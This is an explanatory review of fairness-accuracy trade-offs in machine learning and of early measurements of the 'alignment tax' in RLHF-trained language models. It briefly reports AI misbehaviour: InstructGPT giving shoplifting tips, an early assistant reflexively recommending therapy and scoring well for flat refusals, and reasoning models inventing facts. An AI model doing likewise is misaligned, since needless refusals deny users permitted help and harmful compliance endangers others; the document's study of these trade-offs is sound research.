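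The size of the error in the records matters as well as its direction. Suppose group B really has 40 qualified people, but the records miss ten of them. A model that copies the records is 95% accurate against the truth. Adding the ten missing people raises its accuracy to 100%, but adding ten more to reach parity lowers it to 95% again. Fairness and accuracy therefore rise together only until the model's results match the real difference between the groups.

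Sometimes the data can at least rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues consider a world in which men and women truly succeed at the same rate and the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's sex and true label. They ask whether such a world could have produced two invented datasets about men and women with different degrees.

In one dataset, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Wrong labels among men would have created exceptions to this pattern, so the men's labels must all be correct, and their true success rate is about 71%. Even with the correction most favorable to women, their rate cannot exceed about 41%, so biased labels in an otherwise equal world cannot explain these data.

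The other dataset has less extreme success rates and could have come from a world where both sexes have the same true success rate. That rate could be anything from one-third to two-thirds, and each possible value implies a different correction. Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which correction is right without prior information or further assumptions.

Even the better labels in the school dataset may be biased. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of university admissions, where grades can be a biased measure of potential because discrimination may lead two equally able students to earn different grades. Defrance and colleagues likewise say that some bias probably remains in the actual results. Those results are the right target if a school wants to predict who will pass, but if it wants to identify talent, they may be wrong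 in the same direction as the guesses, though to a lesser degree.

More recent studies have extended the argument to other data, but with fair labels that researchers constructed. Legast, Fouss and Calders took real datasets that showed little discrimination and added controlled amounts of label and selection bias. They found that how well fairness methods work depends on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. Their approach keeps more of the complexity of real data than a full simulation does, but the researchers still decide what form the bias takes.

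Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define a fair world as one where characteristics such as race or sex have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. They use two methods to transform real data to approximate that world, then train models on the transformed data under increasingly strict fairness constraints. In simulations and on US mortgage data, fairness no longer reduced accuracy.

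For the mortgage data, however, nobody has observed what would have happened in the fair world. Leininger and colleagues justify equal outcomes there by assuming that the differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Any transformation that removes the link between group and outcome will also remove the accuracy loss from demographic parity, even if part of that link had other causes. The mortgage result shows that their methods can remove the link, but it is weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong than the students' results are.

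## Fairness methods tested again with better models and equal baselines

In the school experiment, the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness came from using the wrong target. Even when the labels are right, a weak model, a fairness method that sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily or an unequal comparison can exaggerate the loss. Since 2020, several groups have checked for these faults using data from census records, government programmes and house sales.

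### Two errors in comparing fairness methods

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed achieving equalized odds through postprocessing, which changes a trained model's decisions. The method is simple, and many researchers assumed that it lost more accuracy than necessary. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it by altering the training data (preprocessing) or by building the fairness constraint into training (inprocessing). Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested these claims and found two common errors in the comparisons behind them.

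One error is to compare methods that start from different base models. A fairness method can then outperform another simply because its base model predicts better. The other is to compare methods that satisfy the constraint to different degrees. Researchers usually apply postprocessing until the groups' error rates are exactly equal, partly because popular software has no option to stop earlier. Most rival methods leave a gap between those rates, which lets them keep more accuracy.

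The lender's ordinary model shows how much these errors can matter. It was 84% accurate before adjustment to equalized odds and 77.5% accurate after. Suppose the lender also has a better model, with true positive rates of 95% in group A and 80% in group B, and false positive rates of 10% and 15%. The table shows the highest accuracy each model can reach with the same kind of adjustment. The "gap" is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates.

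| Base model | No adjustment | Gap of at most 5 points | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Better | 88% | 85% | 82.5% |

Suppose a researcher applies a new fairness method to the better model, leaves a gap of five points and reaches 84% accuracy. That is 6.5 points above the ordinary model's 77.5%, but the method itself loses a point, since postprocessing the better model to the same gap gives 85%. The gain comes from allowing the gap, which adds 2.5 points, and from using the better model, which adds another 5.

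Unequal baselines can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost to fairness. Subtracting the ordinary model's accuracy after the gap is removed (77.5%) from the better model's accuracy before it is removed (88%) gives a loss of 10.5 points. Removing the gap actually lowers accuracy by 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 5.5 for the better one.

To compare methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt use a step they call "unprocessing". Most models give each person a score and accept everyone above a threshold. Unprocessing keeps the scores of a model trained to be fair but resets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This produces an unconstrained version of the fair model. Cruz and Hardt can then compare two methods' unconstrained accuracy, or postprocess both sets of scores to the same gap between groups and compare accuracy there. For the second comparison, they wrote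 a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

When a fair model makes decisions by applying a threshold to its scores, postprocessing could choose the same threshold. Postprocessing those scores to the same fairness gap therefore cannot reduce accuracy on the data used to choose the thresholds. Cruz and Hardt had to test by experiment whether a single model could supply the best scores for every level of fairness, and whether the result would hold on new data.

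### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, which made 20 algorithms including the four unconstrained types. They trained 50 versions of each algorithm with randomly chosen settings. They did this for five tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income or employment, first with four racial groups and then with two. They added a survey of medical care, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets.

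In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, without considering fairness. They then postprocessed that model's scores to reach a range of fairness gaps and measured the results on new data. In every scenario, the chosen model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

Some of the competing methods lost far more accuracy. One of them, a preprocessing method that learns a new representation of the data, did achieve small gaps. But a researcher who used it to measure how much fairness reduces accuracy would have blamed the fairness constraint for a loss that came mostly from the method.

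On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate unprocessed model had been trained with a fairness method, which had helped by producing better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may partly explain the better scores, since one inprocessing method took about ten times as long to train as its base model.

The choice of groups also affects how hard a test is. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups but only 0.16 with two. On two other tasks, the gap with two groups was below 0.01. Fairness would appear to require almost no loss of accuracy there because there was almost no gap to correct.

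Equal comparisons did not eliminate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Even the best model became less accurate as the permitted gap between groups shrank. Requiring exact equality can be especially wasteful because it may make decisions less accurate, and some of them random, for every group but one. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 made random decisions unnecessary.

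Their result is consistent with theory. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that postprocessing is close to optimal when the underlying scores are close to the best possible. Other researchers have constructed cases where it is not close to optimal, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. All the data were survey-style tables, so the result may not extend to images or text, although studies of safety training can make the same two errors. The ranking of methods also depends on the recorded labels, and changing the labels in the school experiment reversed such a ranking.

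### Programmes that can help a fixed number of people

Overall accuracy matters less to an agency that can help only a few people. Johnson County, Kansas, had the resources to offer mental health support to 500 people over four months, and wanted to reach those most likely to return to jail within a year. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied this programme and three similar problems:

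- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the rental buildings most likely to have serious safety violations. The groups were buildings in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to support the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador who were most likely to drop out. The groups were students who were much older than their classmates and those who were not.
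- DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, could have offered advice on 1,000 requests likely to miss their target. The groups were schools with higher and lower poverty. This case was hypothetical and used public data, while the others came from work with the agencies.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who turned out to have the problem. They measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate), the share of people with the problem whom the programme reaches.

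Suppose 600 white and 400 non-white people in a county will return to jail. A model's list of 500 people includes 180 of the white people and 80 of the non-white people, so precision is 52%. Recall is 30% for white people and 20% for non-white people. To equalise recall, the county replaces white people near the bottom of the list with non-white people who just missed it. If everyone near the cut-off has a 50% chance of returning to jail, the county needs to replace 48 people. Recall becomes 26% in both groups and precision stays at 52%. If the non-white replacements have only a 45% chance, it needs to replace about 51, and precision falls to 51.5%.

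Rodolfa and colleagues made this kind of adjustment by setting a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on past data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do. In their first test in Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models, or 0.3 of a person on a list of 500. The standard deviation of the change across models was 0.87 points.

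They then repeated the test over several periods in all four settings. Before adjustment, the disparities in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County to 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced them, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant. Their small size is more convincing than their lack of significance, which is weak evidence on its own, especially in El Salvador, where the data covered few periods. The remaining loss of precision could still matter in a large programme, since one percentage point is five people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador.

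Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a more complicated method, which used the best model for each group instead of one model for everyone. It did no better, and was less effective at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County data. They suspect that in such a small group, a model can easily perform best by luck. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the method became competitive.

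They also suggest why the loss of accuracy was so small. A short list takes only people with high scores, and many people just above and just below the cut-off have the problem. An agency can therefore replace some people from one group with people from another without losing many correct selections. The loss could be larger in a programme with places for many more people, or where the records predict need much less well for one group. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

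### Choosing among equally accurate models

Separate thresholds require the agency to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Defrance and colleagues point out that agencies often cannot get this information, and using race in decisions may be illegal in the United States. Another option is to train many models and deploy a fairer one.

This option exists because of model multiplicity: many models can be about equally accurate at the same task but make different decisions about particular people. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, give a formula that shows why. If a person has probability p of repaying a loan, reversing the best model's decision about them lowers its expected accuracy by

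|2p − 1| / N

where N is the number of applicants. The cost is zero when p is 50% and largest when the outcome is certain.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups, and the most accurate model accepts 300 from group A and 250 from group B. Fifty of the people it rejects in group B each have a 48% chance of repaying. Accepting all 50 closes the ten-point gap in acceptance rates. The lender can expect two fewer correct decisions, so accuracy falls by 0.2 points. If those 50 people each had only a 30% chance of repaying, closing the gap would lower accuracy by 2 points.

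Dai and colleagues searched for the fairest set of decisions with accuracy close to the highest possible. On two standard datasets, German Credit and Heritage Health, removing the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict income, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points.

A company is unlikely to find such a model without looking for it. Dai and colleagues drew models at random from those within the tolerance, and these were much less fair than the fairest one. Drawing many and keeping one of the fairest gave mixed results, though it worked well on German Credit, where a tolerance of 2 points was enough to cut the gap by 46%. In Johnson County, before adjusting the thresholds, Rodolfa and colleagues found large disparities in every model they trained, so picking the fairest one would not have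 been enough.

Dai and colleagues also show that, in large datasets, the average model within the tolerance loses nearly as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, so a company that accepts a loss of up to one point should expect to lose about one point. Their estimates of the loss are also optimistic, because they allow every possible combination of decisions, including many that no ordinary training method would produce. Dai and colleagues also calculate accuracy from estimated probabilities, not actual outcomes. German Credit has further weaknesses as a test. Cruz and Hardt left it out of their study because it has only 1,000 records, dates from the 1970s and does not reliably identify a person's sex.

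The drawback of multiplicity is that a person may be denied a loan only because the lender happened to choose one of several equally good models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes one response, which is to combine the predictions of many such models instead of relying on one.

### What a search for a fairer model can achieve

US discrimination law gives companies a reason to search for less discriminatory models, because someone who challenges a lender's model can win by showing that an alternative would serve the business equally well with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should look for such alternatives themselves, but warns that "equal accuracy" is an unreliable standard when the labels used for testing are wrong.

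Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far such a search can go, beginning with a problem of proof. Developers normally test a model on data kept out of its training, but a plaintiff may already have seen all the available data. The plaintiff can then construct a rule that makes no mistakes on the lender's old records and has no disparity among its recent applicants, for example by accepting everyone in the old records who repaid and all the recent applicants. This rule would be useless for future decisions. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well on new applicants.

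They also calculate when arithmetic alone makes a disparity unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets how much a false positive matters. A rule with equal selection rates can be at least as useful as the current model only if the current model scores no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) · (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with group 1 having the higher rate. In the lender's original example, n₁, n₂, n₊ and n₋ are all 100, and the repayment rates are 60% and 40%. If λ is 1, U* is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, the same ceiling as in the first table on demographic parity.

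The ordinary model is only 84% accurate, so arithmetic does not rule out a model with equal selection rates and the same accuracy. But finding one might require information about applicants that the lender does not have. The result is therefore consistent with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which shows that a rule satisfying parity performs worse than the best rule the recorded characteristics allow.

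Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But they show that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the best answer, so the difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

To test a simple search in practice, they retrained models on random samples of the training data or with different random starting values. From each batch of 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data and tested it on another. The table gives the results for Adult, relative to the average model in the batch.

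| Type of model and search | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model was also the fairest on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new starting values | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |

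The random forest, which combines many decision trees, became slightly fairer and more useful. But its disparity was the largest of the three model types, and the search removed only a small part of it. Logistic regression became fairer but slightly less useful. On German Credit, where the initial disparity was tiny, no change was statistically significant. The last column also shows that a company can search in good faith and still reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore caution against punishing companies for considering and rejecting such a model.

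Regulators also have limited data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of the claim that no better alternative exists. An alternative is better if it is at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and improves on at least one of these.

### Property taxes, where better information helped both

US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. If a county overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax, which economists call regressive. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* uses 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties, to test whether more accurate valuations are also less regressive. In nearly all the counties, existing valuations were regressive on at least one standard measure.

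Accuracy and fairness are linked because missing information reduces both. Suppose a county has three homes worth $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, but has no data that distinguishes them. Its best guess is $200,000 for each. With a tax of 1% of assessed value, the owner of the cheapest home pays 2% of its real value and the owner of the most expensive pays 0.67%. If the county learns enough to value the homes at $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000, those rates become 1.5% and 0.83%. The average percentage error also falls from 44% to 22%.

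In one experiment, the researchers built two valuation models for each of 2,059 counties. The simpler model used three characteristics of each home, such as floor area and year built, and the other used up to 12 more. Both also used the timing of each sale. The extra characteristics made a statistically significant difference to both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

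Those simple models might have been so poor that almost any change would help, so the second experiment started from counties' actual valuations. The researchers added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as residents' income and education. They excluded states that cap annual increases in valuations, which left 1,619 counties. The new data made no significant difference in 1,381 of these. Accuracy and fairness both improved in 229, and the other nine showed a trade-off.

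Accuracy does not guarantee fairness. When two models have the same average error, the researchers show that the effect on one measure of fairness depends on two changes:

gain in fairness ∝ (Var_new − Var_old) + (MSE_old − MSE_new)

Var is the variance of the predicted values and MSE is the mean squared error, both on a logarithmic scale. Better information usually spreads the predictions out and reduces the error, so both terms are positive. But if a more accurate model's predictions are less spread out, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second.

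Appeals can make home valuations more accurate and more regressive at the same time, because successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for wealthier owners. Owners of expensive homes have more to gain from challenging a high valuation. In Cook County, Illinois, those with the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as those with the cheapest fifth.

The study shows that counties can often improve both measures, but it does not estimate how much a fairness constraint would reduce accuracy, because it tested the effect of adding information instead of imposing a constraint. Its definition of fairness also makes the two measures easier to improve together, since a perfectly accurate valuation is perfectly fair, whereas a perfect prediction can violate demographic parity. Many counties also had plenty of room to improve, since only 16% of offices in a 2019 survey of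 assessors used automated statistical models. A county that already used the best available data and methods might face a trade-off that this study could not detect.

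## The first measurements of the alignment tax, 2021 to 2024

The first groups to measure the alignment tax trained language models to be assistants and then gave them standard tests of ability. Some models lost a great deal of ability and others gained slightly. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are not estimates for current systems. The reasons the results differed are still relevant, and they include the choice of baseline, test and training method.

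### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a pretrained model and often train it first to imitate human-written answers. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it typically predicts a 73% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring one. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty usually discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting behaviour, since it might otherwise exploit mistakes in the reward model. What the language model learns depends on whether the raters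 prefer helpful answers, harmless ones or a mixture.

### Small models lost ability and larger ones gained

Askell and colleagues used a prompt of sample conversations instead of RLHF. They placed it before two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, which ask a model to write short Python functions. The prompt lowered small models' scores, perhaps by confusing them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The next largest model had 2.7 billion, so the effect changed from a loss to a gain somewhere between 2.7 and 13 billion. The small loss on Lambada, the word-guessing test, did not depend much on model size.

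The prompt was 4,600 words long and took up space that a user might need. Askell and colleagues therefore also tried "context distillation", which trains a model to predict without the prompt what the original model predicts with it. This caused a similarly small loss on Lambada. They warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

Their colleagues at Anthropic soon tested a stronger method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, small models scored lower after RLHF and the two largest scored higher. With examples, the two largest did about as well as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical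 no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

Bai and colleagues' experiment may have exaggerated the small models' losses. Almost all the human comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write quite different answers, so the reward model had to score text unlike its training data, and the training of small models was less stable. Listing the possible answers in the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues say that this makes some scores appear to jump suddenly with model size.

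The large models' gains were modest. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the feedback, to models already trained on Python code. The large models improved on HumanEval. Since RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, the result could have depended on how randomly each model chose its words. The group therefore tried ten combinations of sampling settings on the 52-billion-parameter models with and without RLHF and compared the best result for each. The RLHF model still scored higher. Cruz and Hardt wanted fairness methods to be compared on similarly equal terms.

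However, the model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. It already had the ability that RLHF appeared to add, and only needed to be shown the task more clearly. The measured gain therefore came partly from testing the baseline without examples.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

OpenAI's results were less favourable, even though its largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples, which again shows how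 much a little help can improve the baseline.

On several public tests, though, ordinary RLHF lowered scores substantially. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require reasoning about a passage's details, such as comparing numbers. Scores on both tests measure the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The French-to-English translation test also compares the output with reference text. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a paragraph.

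| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Trained on sample answers only | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
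| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some scores rose after ordinary RLHF. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, went from 61% to 71%.

The last column shows the remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx. PPO is the algorithm that adjusts the model, and "ptx" refers to pretraining. During RLHF, the model also keeps practising its original task of predicting ordinary text. Training maximises

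E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. The model gives an answer probability π, π₀ is that probability before RLHF, and β sets the size of the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. The new last term rewards the model for still giving a high probability to z, a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. The term's weight, γ, is zero in ordinary RLHF and 27.8 in InstructGPT.

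With examples in the prompt, this removed all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model scored higher than GPT-3. The contractors liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained with ordinary RLHF. Most of the measured tax therefore came from a training method that let the model forget, rather than from alignment itself.

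Strengthening the penalty for change did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues raised β, which sets the penalty's strength, to 100 times its usual value. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell substantially. The penalty applies only to answers to the requests used in RLHF, which cover far less of what GPT-3 could do than the pretraining text does.

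Adding pretraining text, in the amount OpenAI chose, made RLHF take about twice as long. In Leike's terms, OpenAI removed part of the performance tax by accepting a larger development tax. The development tax was still small, since the final training run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had required.

The main exception is DROP without examples, where the extra updates recovered only about 15% of the loss. One possible reason is that DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, so a correct reply can lose marks for being a full sentence. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" gets only about half marks. Examples in the prompt show the model that a short answer is wanted, and with them the final loss on DROP is 1.9 points instead of 12.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because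 examples can also help a model reason.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. With no examples in the prompt, the model trained only on sample answers scored 15.8 on DROP. The final InstructGPT lost 0.6 points relative to that model, instead of 12.3. These figures suggest that much of the loss came before any reinforcement learning, but they do not divide it exactly between the two stages, because RLHF started from a slightly different version of the model.

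Size alone does not determine whether a model shows an alignment tax. OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters lost ability, while Anthropic's with 52 billion gained. The two groups trained their models differently and also chose different tests. Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice tests, and its large models gained on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. OpenAI's worst losses came on tests that compare the model's wording with a reference text.

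OpenAI's tests also poorly reflected how its customers used the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The contractors' preferences are probably a better measure of InstructGPT's value to a typical customer of the time, though a drop in reading comprehension is still a loss to someone who needs it.

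None of this cost came from refusing harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked, including giving tips on how to steal from a grocery store.

### Averaging the models before and after training

By 2023, researchers had several other ways to stop a model from forgetting. Lin, Lin and colleagues compared them in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They first trained the model to follow instructions. Then they repeatedly had it write several answers to each request and trained it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. The requests came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

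As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily got worse. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. Two studies using the same model and method could therefore have reported opposite results on those questions, depending on when they stopped training.

The remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and restricting training to a small set of changes. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The method that did best, against nearly all the others, was the simplest:

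θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Each parameter of the new model is a weighted average of its value before RLHF, θ₀, and its value afterwards, θ₁, where α is the weight on θ₁. If RLHF changed a parameter from 2 to 3 and α is 0.3, its value in the new model is 2.3. Developers can try many values of α without training the model again, and each gives a different balance between reward and retained ability. At most levels of reward, averaging preserved more ability than the other methods.

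Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Two models can rely on different features of the text to do similar tasks, and each feature sometimes fails. An averaged model can use both sets of features, which helps most in the parts of the network where the tasks have something in common. The lowest layers are likely to be among these parts, because they handle basic properties of words. When the researchers averaged only those layers, the reward and the test scores both improved. The ordinary RLHF model was therefore below the Pareto frontier, and some of its alignment tax was unnecessary for the alignment it achieved.

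This led them to refine the method by giving different parts of the network their own values of α. The change improved the balance again, including on Mistral-7B.

They also tested replaying some of the original pretraining text, a method similar to OpenAI's remedy. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three tests. However, the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data. The comparison does not show that averaging would have beaten PPO-ptx on GPT-3, because the models, algorithms and amounts of data were different.

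Lin's group, like Sun and colleagues, measured the tax from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. OpenAI compared its models with GPT-3, so its measurement also included the effect of learning to follow instructions. Lin's group and OpenAI therefore used "alignment tax" for different quantities.

### Can the tax be negative?

Bai and colleagues called the gains of their large models "alignment bonuses". In 2024, some alignment researchers went further and argued that the field should look for methods with a negative alignment tax, which make a system both safer and more capable. Companies are competing to build more capable systems, so they will adopt such a method even if they care little about safety. RLHF, the leading example, made models less toxic, and the major companies adopted it because it also made their products better. GPT-4, for instance, was both safer and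 far more useful than the raw model OpenAI made it from.

Critics replied that this comparison mixes two kinds of training, because raters reward a model both for answering well and for declining dangerous requests. The reward for answering well probably explains the gain in usefulness. If raters had rewarded only helpfulness, the model might have been at least as capable, and it would have refused less. A company with no interest in safety would release this helpful-only model, not the raw one.

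An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the measured alignment tax. Suppose an aligned model completes 76 of 100 harmless tasks. The table shows the result of subtracting that score from each of three possible baseline scores.

| Baseline | Tasks completed | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 55 | −21 |
| Raw model with examples in its prompt | 68 | −8 |
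| Helpful-only model | 80 | 4 |

The aligned model is the same in every row. Compared with the raw model, it gains 25 tasks by learning to follow instructions and loses four by learning to refuse, for a net gain of 21. Perhaps it now refuses a chemistry question that only sounds dangerous. The net gain is a correct measurement, but it doesn't show how many tasks were lost to safety training.

The raw model is a reasonable baseline for a company deciding whether to train an assistant at all, but the helpful-only model is the right one for deciding whether to make that assistant refuse harmful requests. The critics have the stronger argument, because the worry behind the alignment tax is that developers will skip safety to gain an advantage. Their argument does depend on counting helpfulness as a capability. Askell and colleagues define an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, so by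 that definition a helpful-only model is already partly aligned.

Comparing a model with its raw baseline can also overstate the alignment tax, as the case of InstructGPT shows. Its training put helpfulness first, so it was close to a helpful-only model. Its performance losses relative to GPT-3 came mainly from turning a text predictor into an assistant, and a company with no concern for safety would have faced them too.

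Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless, but their main capability results use raw language models as the baseline. They compared the two kinds of assistant by having people choose between their answers. The helpful-only models were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, and the models trained for both goals were still very helpful.

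Other results from Bai and colleagues show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained only on comparisons about harm did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found more helpful, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models handled both goals better. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

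"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) attributed some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to how the data was collected. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In conversations meant to provoke harm, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed the model what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looked like. A flat refusal was enough for a high score. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem, so that part of the cost was not inherent in making the assistant harmless. The paper proposed collecting better examples to reduce the cost further.

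Two objections would remain even if the tax were negative when measured against the right baseline. One is Byrnes's point that safety work takes resources from other work that might have added more capability. The other is that improving today's assistants does not make a safe version of a much more powerful system easier to build than a dangerous one.

### When safety tests also measure capability

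The case for a negative tax needs separate evidence that a model has become safer and that it has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of them rise closely with general ability and training compute, so the usual tests may not provide that evidence. Developers can then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

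Suppose that, across many models, every ten extra points on a capability test come with eight extra points on a safety test. A new training method raises a model's capability score from 60 to 70 and its safety score from 50 to 59. Any method that raised capability by ten points would be expected to raise safety by eight, so only the ninth point suggests that this method did something specific for safety. Reporting the capability and safety gains as two separate benefits would count most of the same improvement twice.

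The early experiments did not separate alignment from capability. Askell and colleagues, for example, wrote about 200 questions to test whether a model was helpful, honest and harmless, and they acknowledge that they did not try to separate the two. Larger models scored somewhat better even without the prompt meant to align them. The honesty questions were probably the closest to a capability test, since a model that knows more makes fewer false statements.

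The safety benefit can still be real despite the overlap, because a model may cause less harm precisely by understanding requests better. The overlap also does not affect every measure. In tests by Askell and colleagues, larger models produced toxic text more often until the researchers added the prompt. A method that lowers toxicity as models grow therefore achieves something that extra capability alone would not. *Safetywashing* recommends that safety research concentrate on goals of this kind, which researchers can measure separately from general progress.

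Research on newer models gives further reason to doubt that models will become safer as they become more capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on reasoning models published up to June 2025. These models are better than earlier ones at mathematics and coding, but they are often at least as vulnerable to attacks on their safety and privacy. Several of the studies also found that reasoning models invent facts more often. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. RLHF had improved the performance of Anthropic's large models on this test in 2022.

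Developers generally make reasoning models by further training chat models that already follow instructions, so a reasoning model is several training stages removed from the raw pretrained model. When researchers now measure what a reasoning model loses by learning to refuse harmful requests, they usually start from the finished reasoning model, which is much closer to the helpful-only baseline that the critics asked for.

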